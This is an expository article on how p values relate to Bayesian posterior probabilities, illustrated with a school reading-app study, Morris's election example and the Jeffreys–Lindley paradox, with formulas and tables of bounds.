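The result can fail if the prior has more than one peak. Suppose the district was sure that the app would either add 0.1 or take away 0.1, and thought the two outcomes equally probable. The estimate of 0.07 is so much closer to 0.1 than to −0.1 that the probability of harm is only about 1 in 58,000, far below the p value.

It can also fail if the data do not have a monotone likelihood ratio. Casella and Berger's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that very inaccurate estimates are fairly common. For an estimate of 10 (in the curve's own units), the one-sided p value is .032, but a prior that is flat between about −13 and 13 gives the null hypothesis a probability of only .020. Widening this prior raises the probability again. Because the tails are so heavy, an estimate of 10 is almost as probable if the true effect is −1,000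 as if it is 1,000, so including such distant effects adds nearly equal weight to both sides and pulls the probability back towards 1/2. This does not happen with a normal curve, because distant negative effects fit the data far worse than distant positive ones.

### Expecting small effects

People who expect small effects can end up well above the minimum. Suppose the prior is a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and let s be the standard error of the estimate. Combining the two pulls the estimate towards zero, multiplying it by τ²/(τ² + s²). The posterior is also narrower than the flat-prior one, with a variance equal to s² multiplied by the same fraction. Zero is then Cz posterior standard deviations below the new centre, where C is the square root of the fraction:

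P(θ ≤ 0 | data) = Φ(−Cz), with C² = τ²/(τ² + s²).

If the prior's standard deviation equals the standard error, C² is 1/2. For z = 1.96, Cz is then about 1.39, and the probability that the effect goes the other way is .083, more than three times the one-sided p value of .025.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Same, in the units of the reading test | Probability that the app does not help |
|---|---|---|
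| Half a standard error | 0.018 | 19% |
| One standard error | 0.036 | 8.3% |
| Two standard errors | 0.071 | 4.0% |
| 2.8 standard errors | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | no limit | 2.5% |

Greenland and Poole conclude that the p value is a reasonable approximation if the prior is more than twice as wide as the standard error.

C. N. Morris, who gave this formula in a published comment on Casella and Berger's paper, applied it to an election. Candidates from Mr. Allen's party have always received between 40% and 60% of the vote and have won about half the time, so Morris used a normal prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In three possible polls, Allen has the support of 15 of 20 voters, 115 of 200, or 1,046 of 2,000. The one-sided p value is about .02 for each poll, but the probability that Allen is behind is 20% after the first, 4.7% after the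 second and 2.4% after the third.

The smallest poll is the least reassuring. Its p value is low because a lead that large would be rare if the race were tied, but it would also be rare if Allen were comfortably ahead. If 55% of all voters support Allen, a good result for the party, a poll of 20 will show 75% support or more only 5.7% of the time. Morris concluded that a one-sided p value is close to the posterior probability only when the test has good power to detect effects of a realistic size.

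### Is a lower bound any use?

Pratt commented in the same discussion that a small lower bound is "almost useless", because the actual probability may be much higher. If the app has at least a 2.5% probability of not helping, that probability could still be 20%. Pratt did think that the probability is usually close to p in ordinary one-sided problems if the sample is not small and the prior has no sudden jumps. But the theorem does not establish this, and Pratt doubted that real opinions about one-sided questions are often symmetric.

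The probability that the app does not help depends considerably on whether the prior is symmetric about zero. Under a flat prior, the evidence favours benefit over harm by .975 to .025, or 39 to 1. If the district had thought harm four times as probable as benefit, with the prior still flat on each side of zero, the probability that the app does not help would be 9.3%. If it had thought benefit four times as probable as harm, the probability would be 0.6%. Casella and Berger pointed out in their reply to Pratt that even a very wide prior can lead to any probability between 0 and 1 if it jumps at zero.

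They also defended the bound, saying they had wanted to show only that a one-sided p value lies within the range of reasonable posterior probabilities, or at its edge, and so does not necessarily exaggerate the evidence. The theorem does show this. But a reader who wants to know the probability in a particular study still has to choose a prior, and can then calculate the probability directly from the formula.

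James Berger and Thomas Sellke, whose paper on exact null hypotheses appeared in the same issue, drew the opposite conclusion. (James Berger is not related to the paper by Casella and Roger Berger as a co-author.) They praised the theorem but wrote that Casella and Berger's paper "pounds another nail into the coffin of P values". They argued that a useful measure of evidence should mean roughly the same thing wherever people apply it. In a one-sided test, a p value is often about equal to the probability of the null hypothesis. In a test of an exact null hypothesis, they said, one must typically multiply the p value by 10 or more to get that probability. If the null hypothesis is that the effect lies within some distance of zero, the right multiplier is somewhere in between, depending on the distance. A reader would therefore need to know what kind of hypothesis a study was testing before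 interpreting its p value.

This is a strong objection to using p values as a universal scale, but it does not affect the calculation for the reading app, where the question and the prior are explicit.

### Direction and existence

Marsman and Wagenmakers (2017) conclude in *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* that a one-sided p value can serve as a Bayesian test of direction, but only when the exact null hypothesis is known from the outset to be false. Under a flat prior, or any other smooth curve, the probability that the effect is exactly zero is zero both before and after the study. The 2.5% for the reading app is therefore the probability that the app does harm, and includes no probability that it does nothing.

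The direction of an effect is usually easier to establish than its existence. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*, give the example of a father who loses a board game to his son by five games to two. If all possible skill levels of the son are equally credible beforehand, the score favours "the son is better" over "the father is better" by about 5.9 to 1. It favours "the son is better" over "they are equally good" by only 1.3 to 1, because equally matched players often finish a short series at 5–2.

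The same thing happens with the reading app. Suppose the district gives a probability of 1/2 to an effect of exactly zero, and spreads the other half over a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. After the study, there is a 35% probability that the app does nothing, a 2% probability that it does harm and a 63% probability that it helps. If the app has any effect, the probability that the effect is harmful is 3.2%, as in the table above. But the probability that the app does not help is 37%, because it includes the 35% probability of no effect. Statisticians disagree about whether to give an exact value a probability of its own.

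Berger and Sellke answered Morris by keeping the polling numbers but changing the subject to a comparison of two treatments, with a prior probability of 1/2 that the treatments were equally effective. The posterior probability of no difference was 44% for the smallest study, 30% for the middle one and 39% for the largest, compared with Morris's probabilities of 20%, 4.7% and 2.4% for the election. The largest study had nearly perfect power to detect a realistic difference, so good power does not make the p value a good approximation to the posterior probability when the question is whether a difference exists.

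Readers can't tell from a p value alone which null hypothesis a study tested. Senn (2015), in *Double Jeopardy?*, points out that the p value is the same for "zero or less" as for "exactly zero", whereas the Bayesian answers differ radically. To test "zero or less", statisticians calculate the p value at zero, because of all the effects that aren't positive, zero makes a high estimate most probable. They do the same calculation to test "exactly zero".

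Wagenmakers, in *Curiouser and Curiouser*, shows why the hypotheses of no effect and of a negative effect need different treatment. If a large study produces an estimate of exactly zero, it supports no effect over a positive effect as strongly as it could, but it does not help decide between a positive and a negative effect. The one-sided p value is .5 for both comparisons. If the estimate is instead far above zero, a negative effect explains it even worse than no effect does, so the evidence against the two should differ.

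Wagenmakers adds that a one-sided test can misrepresent a sceptic. Suppose a sceptic doubts that pupil size and IQ are related, and then learns of a theory that predicts a positive relation. The theory lets supporters of a relation make a more precise prediction, but the sceptic still believes there is none. A one-sided test with the null hypothesis "zero or less" replaces the sceptic's hypothesis with one that consists almost entirely of negative relations.

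Berger and Sellke make a similar point about a trial of vitamin C for colds. Few people think the vitamin makes colds worse, but many think it has little or no effect. Spreading the probability of "no benefit" evenly over all harmful effects does not represent these beliefs. Stephens finds it ironic that p values are direct probabilities of error only under priors that usually don't suit hypothesis tests, because people tend to run them when the effect may well be close to zero.

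### The case for reading p values this way

The epidemiologists Greenland and Poole think that researchers in their field are usually right to ask about an effect's direction. They argue that health and social scientists rarely have any evidence that an effect is exactly zero, and mostly need to know whether its direction is reasonably certain and whether it is large enough to matter. Gelman, in *From my new article in the journal Epidemiology* (2013), agrees that true effects in these fields are typically not zero. Shi and Yin, in *P-value* (2018), recommend that researchers continue to use p values because they are equivalent to posterior probabilities in one-sided tests.

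Greenland and Poole propose a more cautious reading, in which half the two-sided p value is a lower bound on the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. They apply it to two experiments that Gelman had used as an example. The estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The two-sided p values are .012 and .32, so many researchers would say that the second experiment failed to replicate the first. On Greenland and Poole's reading, the probability that the true effect is negative is at least 0.6% in the first experiment and at least 16% in the second. The probability that the first effect is smaller than the second is at least 14%. These probabilities give no reason to call the results contradictory.

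If half the p value is only a lower bound on the probability that the effect goes the other way, then a small p value is less informative than a large one, contrary to the usual view. A probability of at least 16% means considerable doubt must remain, whereas a probability of at least 0.6% rules out very little. Greenland and Poole accept this consequence and use it to answer Gelman, who is concerned that half the p value often seems too small to be a believable probability. They say it seems too small only to someone who forgets that it is a lower bound.

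Greenland and Poole also accept that the bound is useless in some cases. If many earlier studies show that an effect must be tiny or absent, as with extrasensory perception, the probability of a wrong sign will be far higher than half the p value. But strong priors can be badly mistaken. Jeffreys was highly confident that continents do not drift, and Fisher insisted that the link between smoking and lung cancer was not causal. Greenland and Poole therefore recommend comparing any analysis that uses a strong prior with one that uses a weak prior, to see how much of the conclusion comes from the prior. Half the two-sided p value can provide a rough version of that comparison, but it assumes that the study is free of bias, and they doubt that any study meets that condition.

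## How probable can an exact null hypothesis remain after a small p value?

If the school district gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the reading app has exactly no effect, a two-sided p value of .05 cannot bring that probability down to 5%. With the normal prior used above, it is still 35% after the study. Other priors give different results, but none below 13%, and the minimum is about 30% for the priors that most people would consider reasonable.

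In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) calculated the lowest probability that an exact null hypothesis can have after a given p value. They set its prior probability at 1/2 and spread the other half over the possible effects in the way that made the null hypothesis least probable after the data. The same spread gives the largest Bayes factor against the null hypothesis, called the Bayes factor bound. With a prior probability of 1/2, the minimum probability of the null hypothesis is 1/(1 + bound).

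### From any prior to a normal prior

If any prior is allowed, the one least favorable to the null hypothesis puts all of the alternative's probability on the effect that fits the data best, which is the district's estimate of 0.07. The Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is then exp(z²/2), or 6.8 for z = 1.96, and the null hypothesis still has a probability of 12.8%. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage published this result in a psychology journal in 1963. Nobody could honestly hold this prior before the study, because it depends on the data.

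Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, give an example with a plausible null hypothesis. Someone who claims extrasensory perception predicts 220 of 400 coin flips correctly, and the two-sided p value is almost exactly .05. Even under the best-fitting alternative, that this person is right 55% of the time, the data are no more than 7.5 times as probable as they would be under guessing.

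A stricter requirement is that the prior be symmetric about zero. The symmetric prior least favorable to the null hypothesis splits the alternative's probability equally between effects of about 0.07 and −0.07. The half on −0.07 adds almost no support for the alternative, since a harmful app would hardly ever produce the district's result. The bound therefore drops to 3.4, and the null hypothesis's minimum probability rises to 22.7%.

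This prior is still odd, because it allows an effect of 0.07 but not one of 0.03. Berger and Sellke therefore also required a single peak at zero. For the reading app, the worst such prior is flat between about −0.1 and 0.1 and zero elsewhere, which gives a bound of 2.4 and a minimum of 29.0%. If the prior must be a normal curve centred on zero, the worst standard deviation is about 0.06, which gives a bound of 2.1 and a minimum of 32.1%.

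The table gives the minimum probability of the null hypothesis for several two-sided p values, always starting from 1/2.

| Priors allowed for a real effect | p = .10 | p = .05 | p = .01 | p = .001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20.5% | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
| Symmetric | 34.0% | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 39.0% | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Normal, centred on zero | 41.2% | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

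For symmetric priors with a single peak, the minimum probability of the null hypothesis is about 6 times the p value at .05, 11 times at .01 and 18 times at .001. Reading p as this probability therefore gives a proportionally larger error as p gets smaller, although the null hypothesis does become improbable. Berger and Delampady found similar minimums for tests of proportions, where the data are counts and the normal curve is only an approximation.

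For the null hypothesis to have a probability of 5% after p = .05, its starting probability must be well below 1/2. It can be at most 15% under the symmetric prior least favorable to the null, and at most 11% if the prior must also have a single peak. Berger and Sellke doubted that anyone would be impressed by a researcher who gave the null hypothesis a probability of 10%, ran a study and then rejected it at 5%.

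As a rough correction, they suggested that readers used to counting standard errors treat a result 2 standard errors from zero as mild evidence against an exact null hypothesis, 3 as significant and 4 as highly significant. I. J. Good, a statistician who had compared p values with Bayes factors for some forty years, wrote in a comment on the paper that p = .05 is a reason to collect more data, provided the experiment was worth doing.

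A minimum probability is most useful when it is high. If the null hypothesis had a prior probability of 1/2, the district cannot dismiss it after p = .05. After p = .001, its probability is at least 1.8% but could be higher, and Berger and Sellke concluded that researchers need to state a prior to find out how much higher.

### A bound calculated from the p value alone

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001) proposes a simpler bound that requires only the p value. Sellke's *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (2017) derives this bound from how p values behave over many studies.

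If the null hypothesis is true, all p values between 0 and 1 are equally probable, so their density is a flat line at height 1. If there is a real effect, small p values are more common than large ones, and the density should fall smoothly as p increases. A simple family of curves with this shape is

f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), with 0 < ξ ≤ 1.

The curve is flat when ξ is 1, and smaller values of ξ concentrate more of the p values near zero. Because the density under the null hypothesis is 1, the height f(p) is also the Bayes factor for someone who knows only the p value.

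The remaining step is to find the ξ that makes this height as large as possible at the observed p. The logarithm of f(p) is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p. Its slope as ξ changes is 1/ξ + ln p, which is zero when ξ = −1/ln p. At that value p^ξ equals 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and so

largest Bayes factor = 1/(−e p ln p).

The formula applies when p is below 1/e, or about .37. For larger p values, the best choice within the family is ξ = 1, the flat line, and the bound is 1. The probability of a p value at or below p is p^ξ in this family, so whenever the formula applies, the most damaging alternative is one under which about 37% of studies would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

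| Two-sided p value | Bayes factor bound | Minimum probability of the null hypothesis | Probability if the Bayes factor is three quarters of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.46 | 28.9% | 35% |
| .01 | 7.99 | 11.1% | 14% |
| .005 | 13.9 | 6.7% | 9% |
| .001 | 53.3 | 1.8% | 2.4% |

Both probability columns assume a prior probability of 1/2. The last column uses Sellke's rule of thumb for studies with moderate power. If half of all real effects would give a p value below some level between .01 and .05, the actual Bayes factor tends to be about three quarters of the bound. For p = .05, the rule gives the same 35% as the district's normal prior.

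Real p values need not follow any curve in this family, but the bound also holds under a weaker condition. The condition concerns the fraction of p values at or below a cut-off that are within 10% of it. If the null hypothesis were true, this fraction would be 10% at every cut-off. The bound holds if, for real effects, the fraction keeps falling as the cut-off gets smaller, and if the same is true for every other percentage in place of 10%. Statisticians call this a decreasing hazard rate.

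Sellke expected some readers to doubt this argument and checked the formula against standard tests. For a two-sided normal test, no normal prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor above the formula's bound. Symmetric priors with a single peak can give slightly larger Bayes factors, up to 8.17 at p = .01, compared with 7.99 from the formula. Symmetric priors with two peaks can exceed the formula by more, with a bound of 3.4 at p = .05.

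The formula can also fail in small samples when researchers estimate the standard deviation from the data. In a t test on four observations with p = .001, the Bayes factor can be more than two and a half times the formula's maximum. With normal priors for the standardized effect, the formula holds with at least 11 observations at p = .05 and at least 20 at p = .001. Sellke mentions that it may also fail if researchers run full studies only after promising pilot data, because the real effects they test may then cluster a standard error or two above zero instead of peaking at zero. The formula is therefore a good rule of thumb, but only the bounds for stated classes of priors are strict.

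### Why p = .05 is such weak evidence

Sellke and colleagues explain the gap with a simulation of drug tests, in which every probability is a frequency. A computer generates results for a long series of experimental drugs, half of which have a negligible effect, and calculates a p value for each. It then selects the tests with a p value very close to .05 and counts how many of those drugs have a negligible effect.

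If half of all the drugs tested are ineffective, then among tests with p values close to .05, at least 23% of the drugs do nothing, whatever the sizes of the real effects, and the figure is typically close to 50%. Among tests with p values close to .01, the minimum is 7% and the typical figure is about 15%. The minimum at .05 falls to 12% if a third of the drugs tested are ineffective, and rises to 35% if two thirds are. The .05 figures apply to p values near .05, not to all p values below it, many of which are much smaller.

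To see why, consider how often a p value falls between .04 and .05. For a drug that does nothing, this happens in 1% of tests. For a drug that works, the frequency depends on how large the effect is compared with the standard error:

| True effect, in standard errors | Share of p values between .04 and .05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% |

A small effect seldom produces a result as far from zero as 2 standard errors, and a large effect usually produces one much further away, with a p value far below .04. The share of results in this range is greatest when the true effect is about 2 standard errors, and even then it is only 3.7 times the share for useless drugs. Real drugs have effects of many sizes, so the average ratio is lower. For an effect of 4 standard errors, a p value in this range is evidence for the null hypothesis, because useless drugs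 produce it twice as often.

### Is it fair to put half the probability on one point?

Casella and Berger had found that no such gap arises for the hypothesis that an effect is zero or negative. They blamed the gap on putting half of the prior probability on a single value. They wrote that most experimenters want to show that a new treatment is better, not merely different, so the natural null hypothesis is that it is no better.

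They also proved that, when the estimate is positive, concentrating the null hypothesis's prior probability at zero favours it as much as possible. Suppose the district gives a probability of 1/2 to the app helping, and spreads this over positive effects in the shape of the right half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives the other half to the null hypothesis that the app does not help. If it spreads that half over harmful effects in the same way, the probability that the app does not help is 3.2% after the study. If it puts the whole half on zero, the probability is 22%.

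Casella and Berger considered a test of exactly zero against positive effects only. If the null hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, it keeps a probability of at least 21% after a one-sided p value of .05. Testing in both directions is therefore not what keeps the null hypothesis probable.

Stephen Vardeman, who commented on both papers, argued that scientists do not think this way. In his example, a physicist asked to sketch a curve of beliefs about the speed of light would draw a single hump around the current best value, with no spike on it. Vardeman thought good scientists treat their theories as useful fictions, and that any reluctance to give up a theory should be counted in the losses attached to a decision rather than in the probabilities.

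The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes up the objection in a 2017 blog post, *Why significance testers should reject the argument to “redefine statistical significance”*. She quotes a later remark by Casella and Roger Berger that "Bayes point null posterior probabilities are much too big" and that p values are not too small. Mayo argues that anyone who criticizes p values for disagreeing with these probabilities is assuming that the probabilities are the right standard, which is what they need to prove.

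Mayo also quotes Stephen Senn, who argues that a change of prior calls for a change of standard. Harold Jeffreys, who introduced the prior with a spike at zero, would accept whichever hypothesis ended up with a probability above 1/2. Senn says that using this prior while still requiring the null hypothesis to have a probability below 5% is like basing a child's dose on weight instead of age but keeping the same number, with kilograms in place of years. Jeffreys's standard would reject a null hypothesis with a probability of 29%. This weakens the claim that p = .05 misleads people about which hypothesis is more probable, but a reader who takes p = .05 to mean that the null hypothesis is almost certainly false is still mistaken.

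James Berger and his co-authors replied that an exact null hypothesis is usually shorthand for a narrow range of effects around zero. Berger and Delampady note that even an experiment on extrasensory perception will usually have small biases, which rule out an effect of exactly zero. People instead find it credible that the effect is negligible. The probability of 1/2 applies to this whole range, and the single point at zero only simplifies the calculation.

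The simplification is accurate only if the range is narrow compared with the standard error. Berger and Delampady calculated that it changes the Bayes factor by little more than 10% if the range extends no more than about a quarter of a standard error either side of zero. For the reading app, a quarter of a standard error is 0.009 standard deviations, so the district can use an exact null hypothesis if "no effect" means an effect between −0.009 and 0.009. The range would be too wide for the simplification if the district counted any effect below 0.03 as negligible.

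The approximation also fails in very large samples. With a hundred times as many pairs, the standard error would be a tenth as large, and the range would have to lie within 0.0009 of zero for the approximation to hold. Berger and Delampady hold the p value at .05 and calculate the minimum probability of the null hypothesis for ranges of different widths. The minimum falls from .29 for a single point towards .05 for a very wide range, where only one edge of the range matters and the test is in effect one-sided.

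The district can use these figures to decide whether the spike suits its case. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no spike, the probability of an effect within 0.009 of zero is about 7%. Giving this range a probability of 1/2 makes sense only if the district has a particular reason to expect no effect, for example because many similar apps have had no detectable effect. Researchers testing experimental drugs often have such a reason, since many of these drugs turn out to do nothing. Researchers comparing two established teaching methods usually don't, because the methods' effects almost certainly differ a little.

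Berger and Delampady accept this limit. They write that researchers must distinguish exact hypotheses that people seriously believe from those stated for convenience, and that their results apply only to the first kind. But Berger and Sellke point out that researchers test exact null hypotheses all the time, whether or not they should, and that statisticians ought to make sure the results are interpreted properly.

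Berger and Delampady also reply that the Bayes factor does not depend on the prior probability of the null hypothesis. A critic who rejects a prior probability of 1/2 must still accept that p = .05 changes the odds against an exact zero by a factor of only about 2.5. This is correct, but it does not fully answer Casella and Berger, because the Bayes factor depends on how probability is distributed over the effects that the null hypothesis allows. In the example above, the Bayes factor favoring the claim that the app helps is 3.6 to 1 when the null hypothesis is concentrated at zero and 30 to 1 when it is spread over harmful effects.

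Casella and Berger prefer that researchers report a confidence interval in most of these problems. Berger and Delampady object that an interval does not measure how strongly the data count against a special value. For the reading app, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.14, so zero is at its edge. Yet on average, the effects inside the interval fit the data only about four times as well as zero does. Berger and Delampady recommend reporting a Bayes factor to measure the evidence against zero and an interval to indicate how large the effect might be.

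### The proposal to lower the threshold to .005

In 2018 James Berger and many other researchers used Bayes factor bounds to argue for lowering the significance threshold from .05 to .005. According to Mayo, they put the Bayes factor for p = .005 between about 14 and 26. The lower figure matches the 13.9 from the formula 1/(−e p ln p), and the upper one is the bound for symmetric priors. If the null hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, these Bayes factors reduce it to between 4% and 7%, which is close to the 5% that many people imagine p = .05 to mean.

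The null hypothesis is more likely to remain true at the new threshold when real effects are rare. The psychologist Richard Morey pointed out to Mayo that the proposal's own prior odds of a real effect were 1 to 10. A Bayes factor of 26 then gives posterior odds of 2.6 to 1, so the null hypothesis still has a probability of 28%. With a Bayes factor of 14, the probability is 42%.

A stricter threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. Mayo calculates that a test with 80% power at the .05 level has only 50% power at the .005 level for the same effect. The proposal recommended larger samples to make up for this. The school district would need about 1,330 pairs of pupils instead of 784 for 80% power.

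Mayo objects mainly to the reasoning, since a researcher could have other grounds for wanting a stricter test. The figure 26 comes from comparing an effect of zero with effects of about 2.8 standard errors in either direction. Someone who gets z = 2.8 would not normally claim that the true effect is that large, because the lower limit of the 95% interval is only 0.84 standard errors. Advocates of the bound can answer that they chose this comparison because, among symmetric priors, it is the most favourable to a real effect. Mayo replies that people who wanted to make the best case for an effect would not have put a spike of prior probability at zero.

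Daniël Lakens and colleagues argued in another reply that researchers should choose and justify a significance level for each study instead of adopting a new common one.

### A bound that changes with the sample size

The bounds above depend on the p value and not on the number of observations. With a fixed prior, however, the same p value is weaker evidence against an exact null hypothesis in a large study than in a moderately sized one. Betancourt, Clare and Pericchi (2026) propose a bound that accounts for sample size in *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors*.

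Their starting point is a problem with vague priors. A flat prior is improper, so it does not give a definite Bayes factor for a test of an exact value. An intrinsic Bayes factor gets round this by using a very small part of the data, such as one observation, to turn the flat prior into a proper one. The researcher then calculates the Bayes factor from the remaining data and averages the results over the different observations that could have played this part. Betancourt and colleagues replace the average with the single imaginary observation that is worst for the null hypothesis. For the average of n observations with a known standard deviation, the result is

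largest intrinsic Bayes factor = exp(z²/2)/√n.

With one observation, this equals the bound for all possible priors. For the reading app, it is 6.8 divided by 28, or 0.24. The data therefore favour the null hypothesis by at least 4 to 1, so if its prior probability was 1/2, its probability is now at least 80%.

But the district's own normal prior gave a Bayes factor of 1.8 in favour of an effect, far above this supposed maximum. The two results are compatible because the new bound applies only to intrinsic Bayes factors, whose priors are very wide. Here the imaginary observation leads to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, ten times as wide as the district's. Under that prior, it would not be unusual for an app to raise or lower scores by a full standard deviation. A district that expects any effect to be around 0.1 has no reason to accept the figure of 80%.

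## Why does the same p value mean different things at different sample sizes?

A p value depends on how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero. Standard errors shrink as studies get larger, so p = .05 corresponds to a sizeable estimated effect in a small study and a tiny one in a very large study. If the alternative hypothesis predicts mostly larger effects, a tiny estimate fits it badly and can make the null hypothesis more probable than it was before the study.

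### One prior instead of a bound

Most of the bounds in the previous section use whichever prior is worst for the null hypothesis, so they are the same at every sample size. To see what sample size does, we have to keep one prior fixed. Berger and Sellke used a normal curve centred on the null value, with the same standard deviation as a single observation. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior, because it carries as much information as one observation would. If the null hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, its probability after n observations is

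P(H₀ | data) = 1/(1 + B), with B = exp{z²/[2(1 + 1/n)]} / √(1 + n).

B is the Bayes factor for the alternative hypothesis. Its numerator depends mainly on z, and therefore on the p value, while its denominator depends only on the number of observations. For p = .05 and n = 100, the numerator is 6.7 and the denominator is about 10, so B is 0.67 and the null hypothesis has a probability of 60%.

| Two-sided p value | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
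|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 35% | 37% | 52% | 60% | 82% |
| .01 | 21% | 14% | 22% | 27% | 53% |
| .001 | 8.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 12.4% |

With 50 observations, p = .05 leaves the null hypothesis slightly more probable than it was before the study, and with 1,000 observations even p = .01 does. In tiny samples, the null's probability at a given p value falls as observations are added, because a study with only one or two is too imprecise to separate the hypotheses well. For p = .05, the probability is lowest at about three observations, where it equals the 32% minimum for normal priors.

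Berger and Sellke did not defend this prior, and they worried most about its width. For a prior whose standard deviation is τ times that of one observation, nτ² replaces n in the formula. The school district's prior for the reading app had a standard deviation of 0.1, so its 784 pairs of pupils count as only 7.84 observations, and the formula gives the same 35% as before. If the district had tested 78,400 pairs and again got p = .05, the null hypothesis would have a probability of 80%. With a narrower prior, p = .05 still favours the null hypothesis if the sample is large enough, but the sample has to be larger.

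### How the null hypothesis gains

Suppose three studies of very different sizes all give p = .05, and the effect size under the alternative hypothesis has a unit-information prior. Effects are measured in standard deviations of a single observation.

| Observations | Estimated effect | Bayes factor for the null hypothesis | Probability of the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 60% |
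| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 15 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 147 | 99.3% |

From one row to the next, the standard error falls to a tenth, so the estimate must also fall to a tenth to stay 1.96 standard errors from zero. The null hypothesis predicts estimates within a few standard errors of zero, so its probability is now concentrated in a range a tenth as wide and is ten times as dense there. The predictions of the alternative hypothesis hardly change. It still spreads probability over effects of one or two standard deviations in either direction, and gives very little to the narrow range around zero that contains the estimate. The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis therefore grows in proportion to √n.

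Harold Jeffreys explained this by comparing coincidences. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* reproduces passages in which he wrote that if a real effect could have been anywhere in a wide range, it would be remarkable to find it very close to zero. If the estimate is many standard errors from zero, the null hypothesis requires the greater coincidence. Jeffreys's rule was to accept the hypothesis that required the smaller coincidence.

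According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013), when p = .05, the probability of the null hypothesis reaches 95% at 16,818 observations. A researcher could then reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level while a Bayesian colleague with the same data was 95% sure that it was true. This conflict, known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, arises in large enough studies for any p value above zero and almost any prior that does not change with the sample size.

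An example adapted from I. J. Good shows the same thing without a prior for the size of the effect. A bag contains ten balls, some white and some black, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back. Drawing 120 white balls in 200 draws gives a p value of about .006, and so does drawing 9,690 in 19,000. The first sample is 60% white, which matches a bag with six white balls, and it favours that bag over the null hypothesis by about 56 to 1. The second sample is 51% white. No bag of ten balls can be 51% white, and the closest is the one with five. This sample therefore favours the null hypothesis over the next closest bag, with six white balls, by more than 10¹³⁰ to 1. A frequentist could fairly answer that this problem calls for a different test that compares the possible bags directly.

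The paradox compares different studies that happen to have the same p value, rather than following one study as it grows. Robert points out that if there is a real effect, z increases without limit as data accumulate, and both the p value and the Bayes factor eventually lead to rejecting the null hypothesis. For a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, z would be around 10 after 10,000 observations. If the null hypothesis is true, its posterior probability approaches 1, but the p value still varies between 0 and 1 and falls below .05 in one study in twenty, however large the studies are.

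### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Jeffreys published the result in 1935, more than twenty years before the paper that made it famous. He objected to the custom of calling an estimate real once it reached a fixed multiple of its standard error. In one of his tests, the multiple at which the data favour neither hypothesis rises from 2.04 for 100 observations to 2.96 for 10,000 and 3.33 for 100,000.

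Jeffreys applied his test to a real case from astronomy, in which the orbit of Venus seemed to shift slightly more than Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted. The discrepancy was 3.5 standard errors, which gives a p value of about .0004. The estimate rested on 12,319 observations, and Jeffreys calculated a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of no real anomaly. He admitted to Ronald Fisher that there was "not much to spare". The formula above gives a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of a real anomaly, so the verdict depended on the exact form of the test. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had also dismissed the anomaly, because it was the largest of fifteen. Fisher was inclined to trust Eddington on astronomy, but added that the p value after allowing for the fifteen comparisons was .006, which was ordinarily small enough to claim significance.

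Jeffreys thought such disagreements would arise only "once in a blue moon", because the critical multiple rises so slowly. Dennis Lindley took them more seriously. In *A statistical paradox* (1957), he described a result that is significant at the 5% level even though the null hypothesis has a probability of 95%, and concluded that the 5% level means different things in small and large samples. Lindley credited Jeffreys with the idea but seems not to have known how much Jeffreys had written about it.

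Lindley's equation also left out the width of the prior. M. S. Bartlett corrected this later the same year and pointed out another problem. If the prior under the alternative hypothesis is spread evenly over an unlimited range of effects, the Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis infinitely strongly whatever the data are. Bartlett called this a "silly answer". Jeffreys had noticed the problem in 1935 and concluded that a test requires some idea of how large the effect could be.

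### What is at fault?

Statisticians agree on the mathematics but disagree about what it discredits. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) dismisses as trivial the answer that p values and Bayes factors need not agree because they measure different things. It argues that the deeper issue is that the Bayes factor changes with sample size even when the p value stays the same.

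Many Bayesians blame the p value for the paradox. Fisher had written that an accurately calculated p value already fully accounts for sample size, so readers need only look at the p value itself. The paradox is a serious problem for that claim, but less of a problem for Neyman and Pearson's theory, which does not treat p values as evidence. On their theory, the mistake is using .05 for every study. A very large study has more power than it needs, so the researcher can give up some of it to make false positives rarer. Egon Pearson called this "quite legitimate" in 1953. A researcher who minimizes a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, instead of fixing the false positive rate at 5%, will require a larger z in larger studies, much as Jeffreys did.

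Others, such as Villa and Walker (2015) in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attribute the paradox to wide priors, treating it as what happens when the prior's variance goes to infinity. Robert shows that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since widening the prior for a single observation has the same effect on the formula as adding observations under a fixed prior. For Robert, the most important lesson is that improper priors need special caution in tests of an exact null hypothesis.

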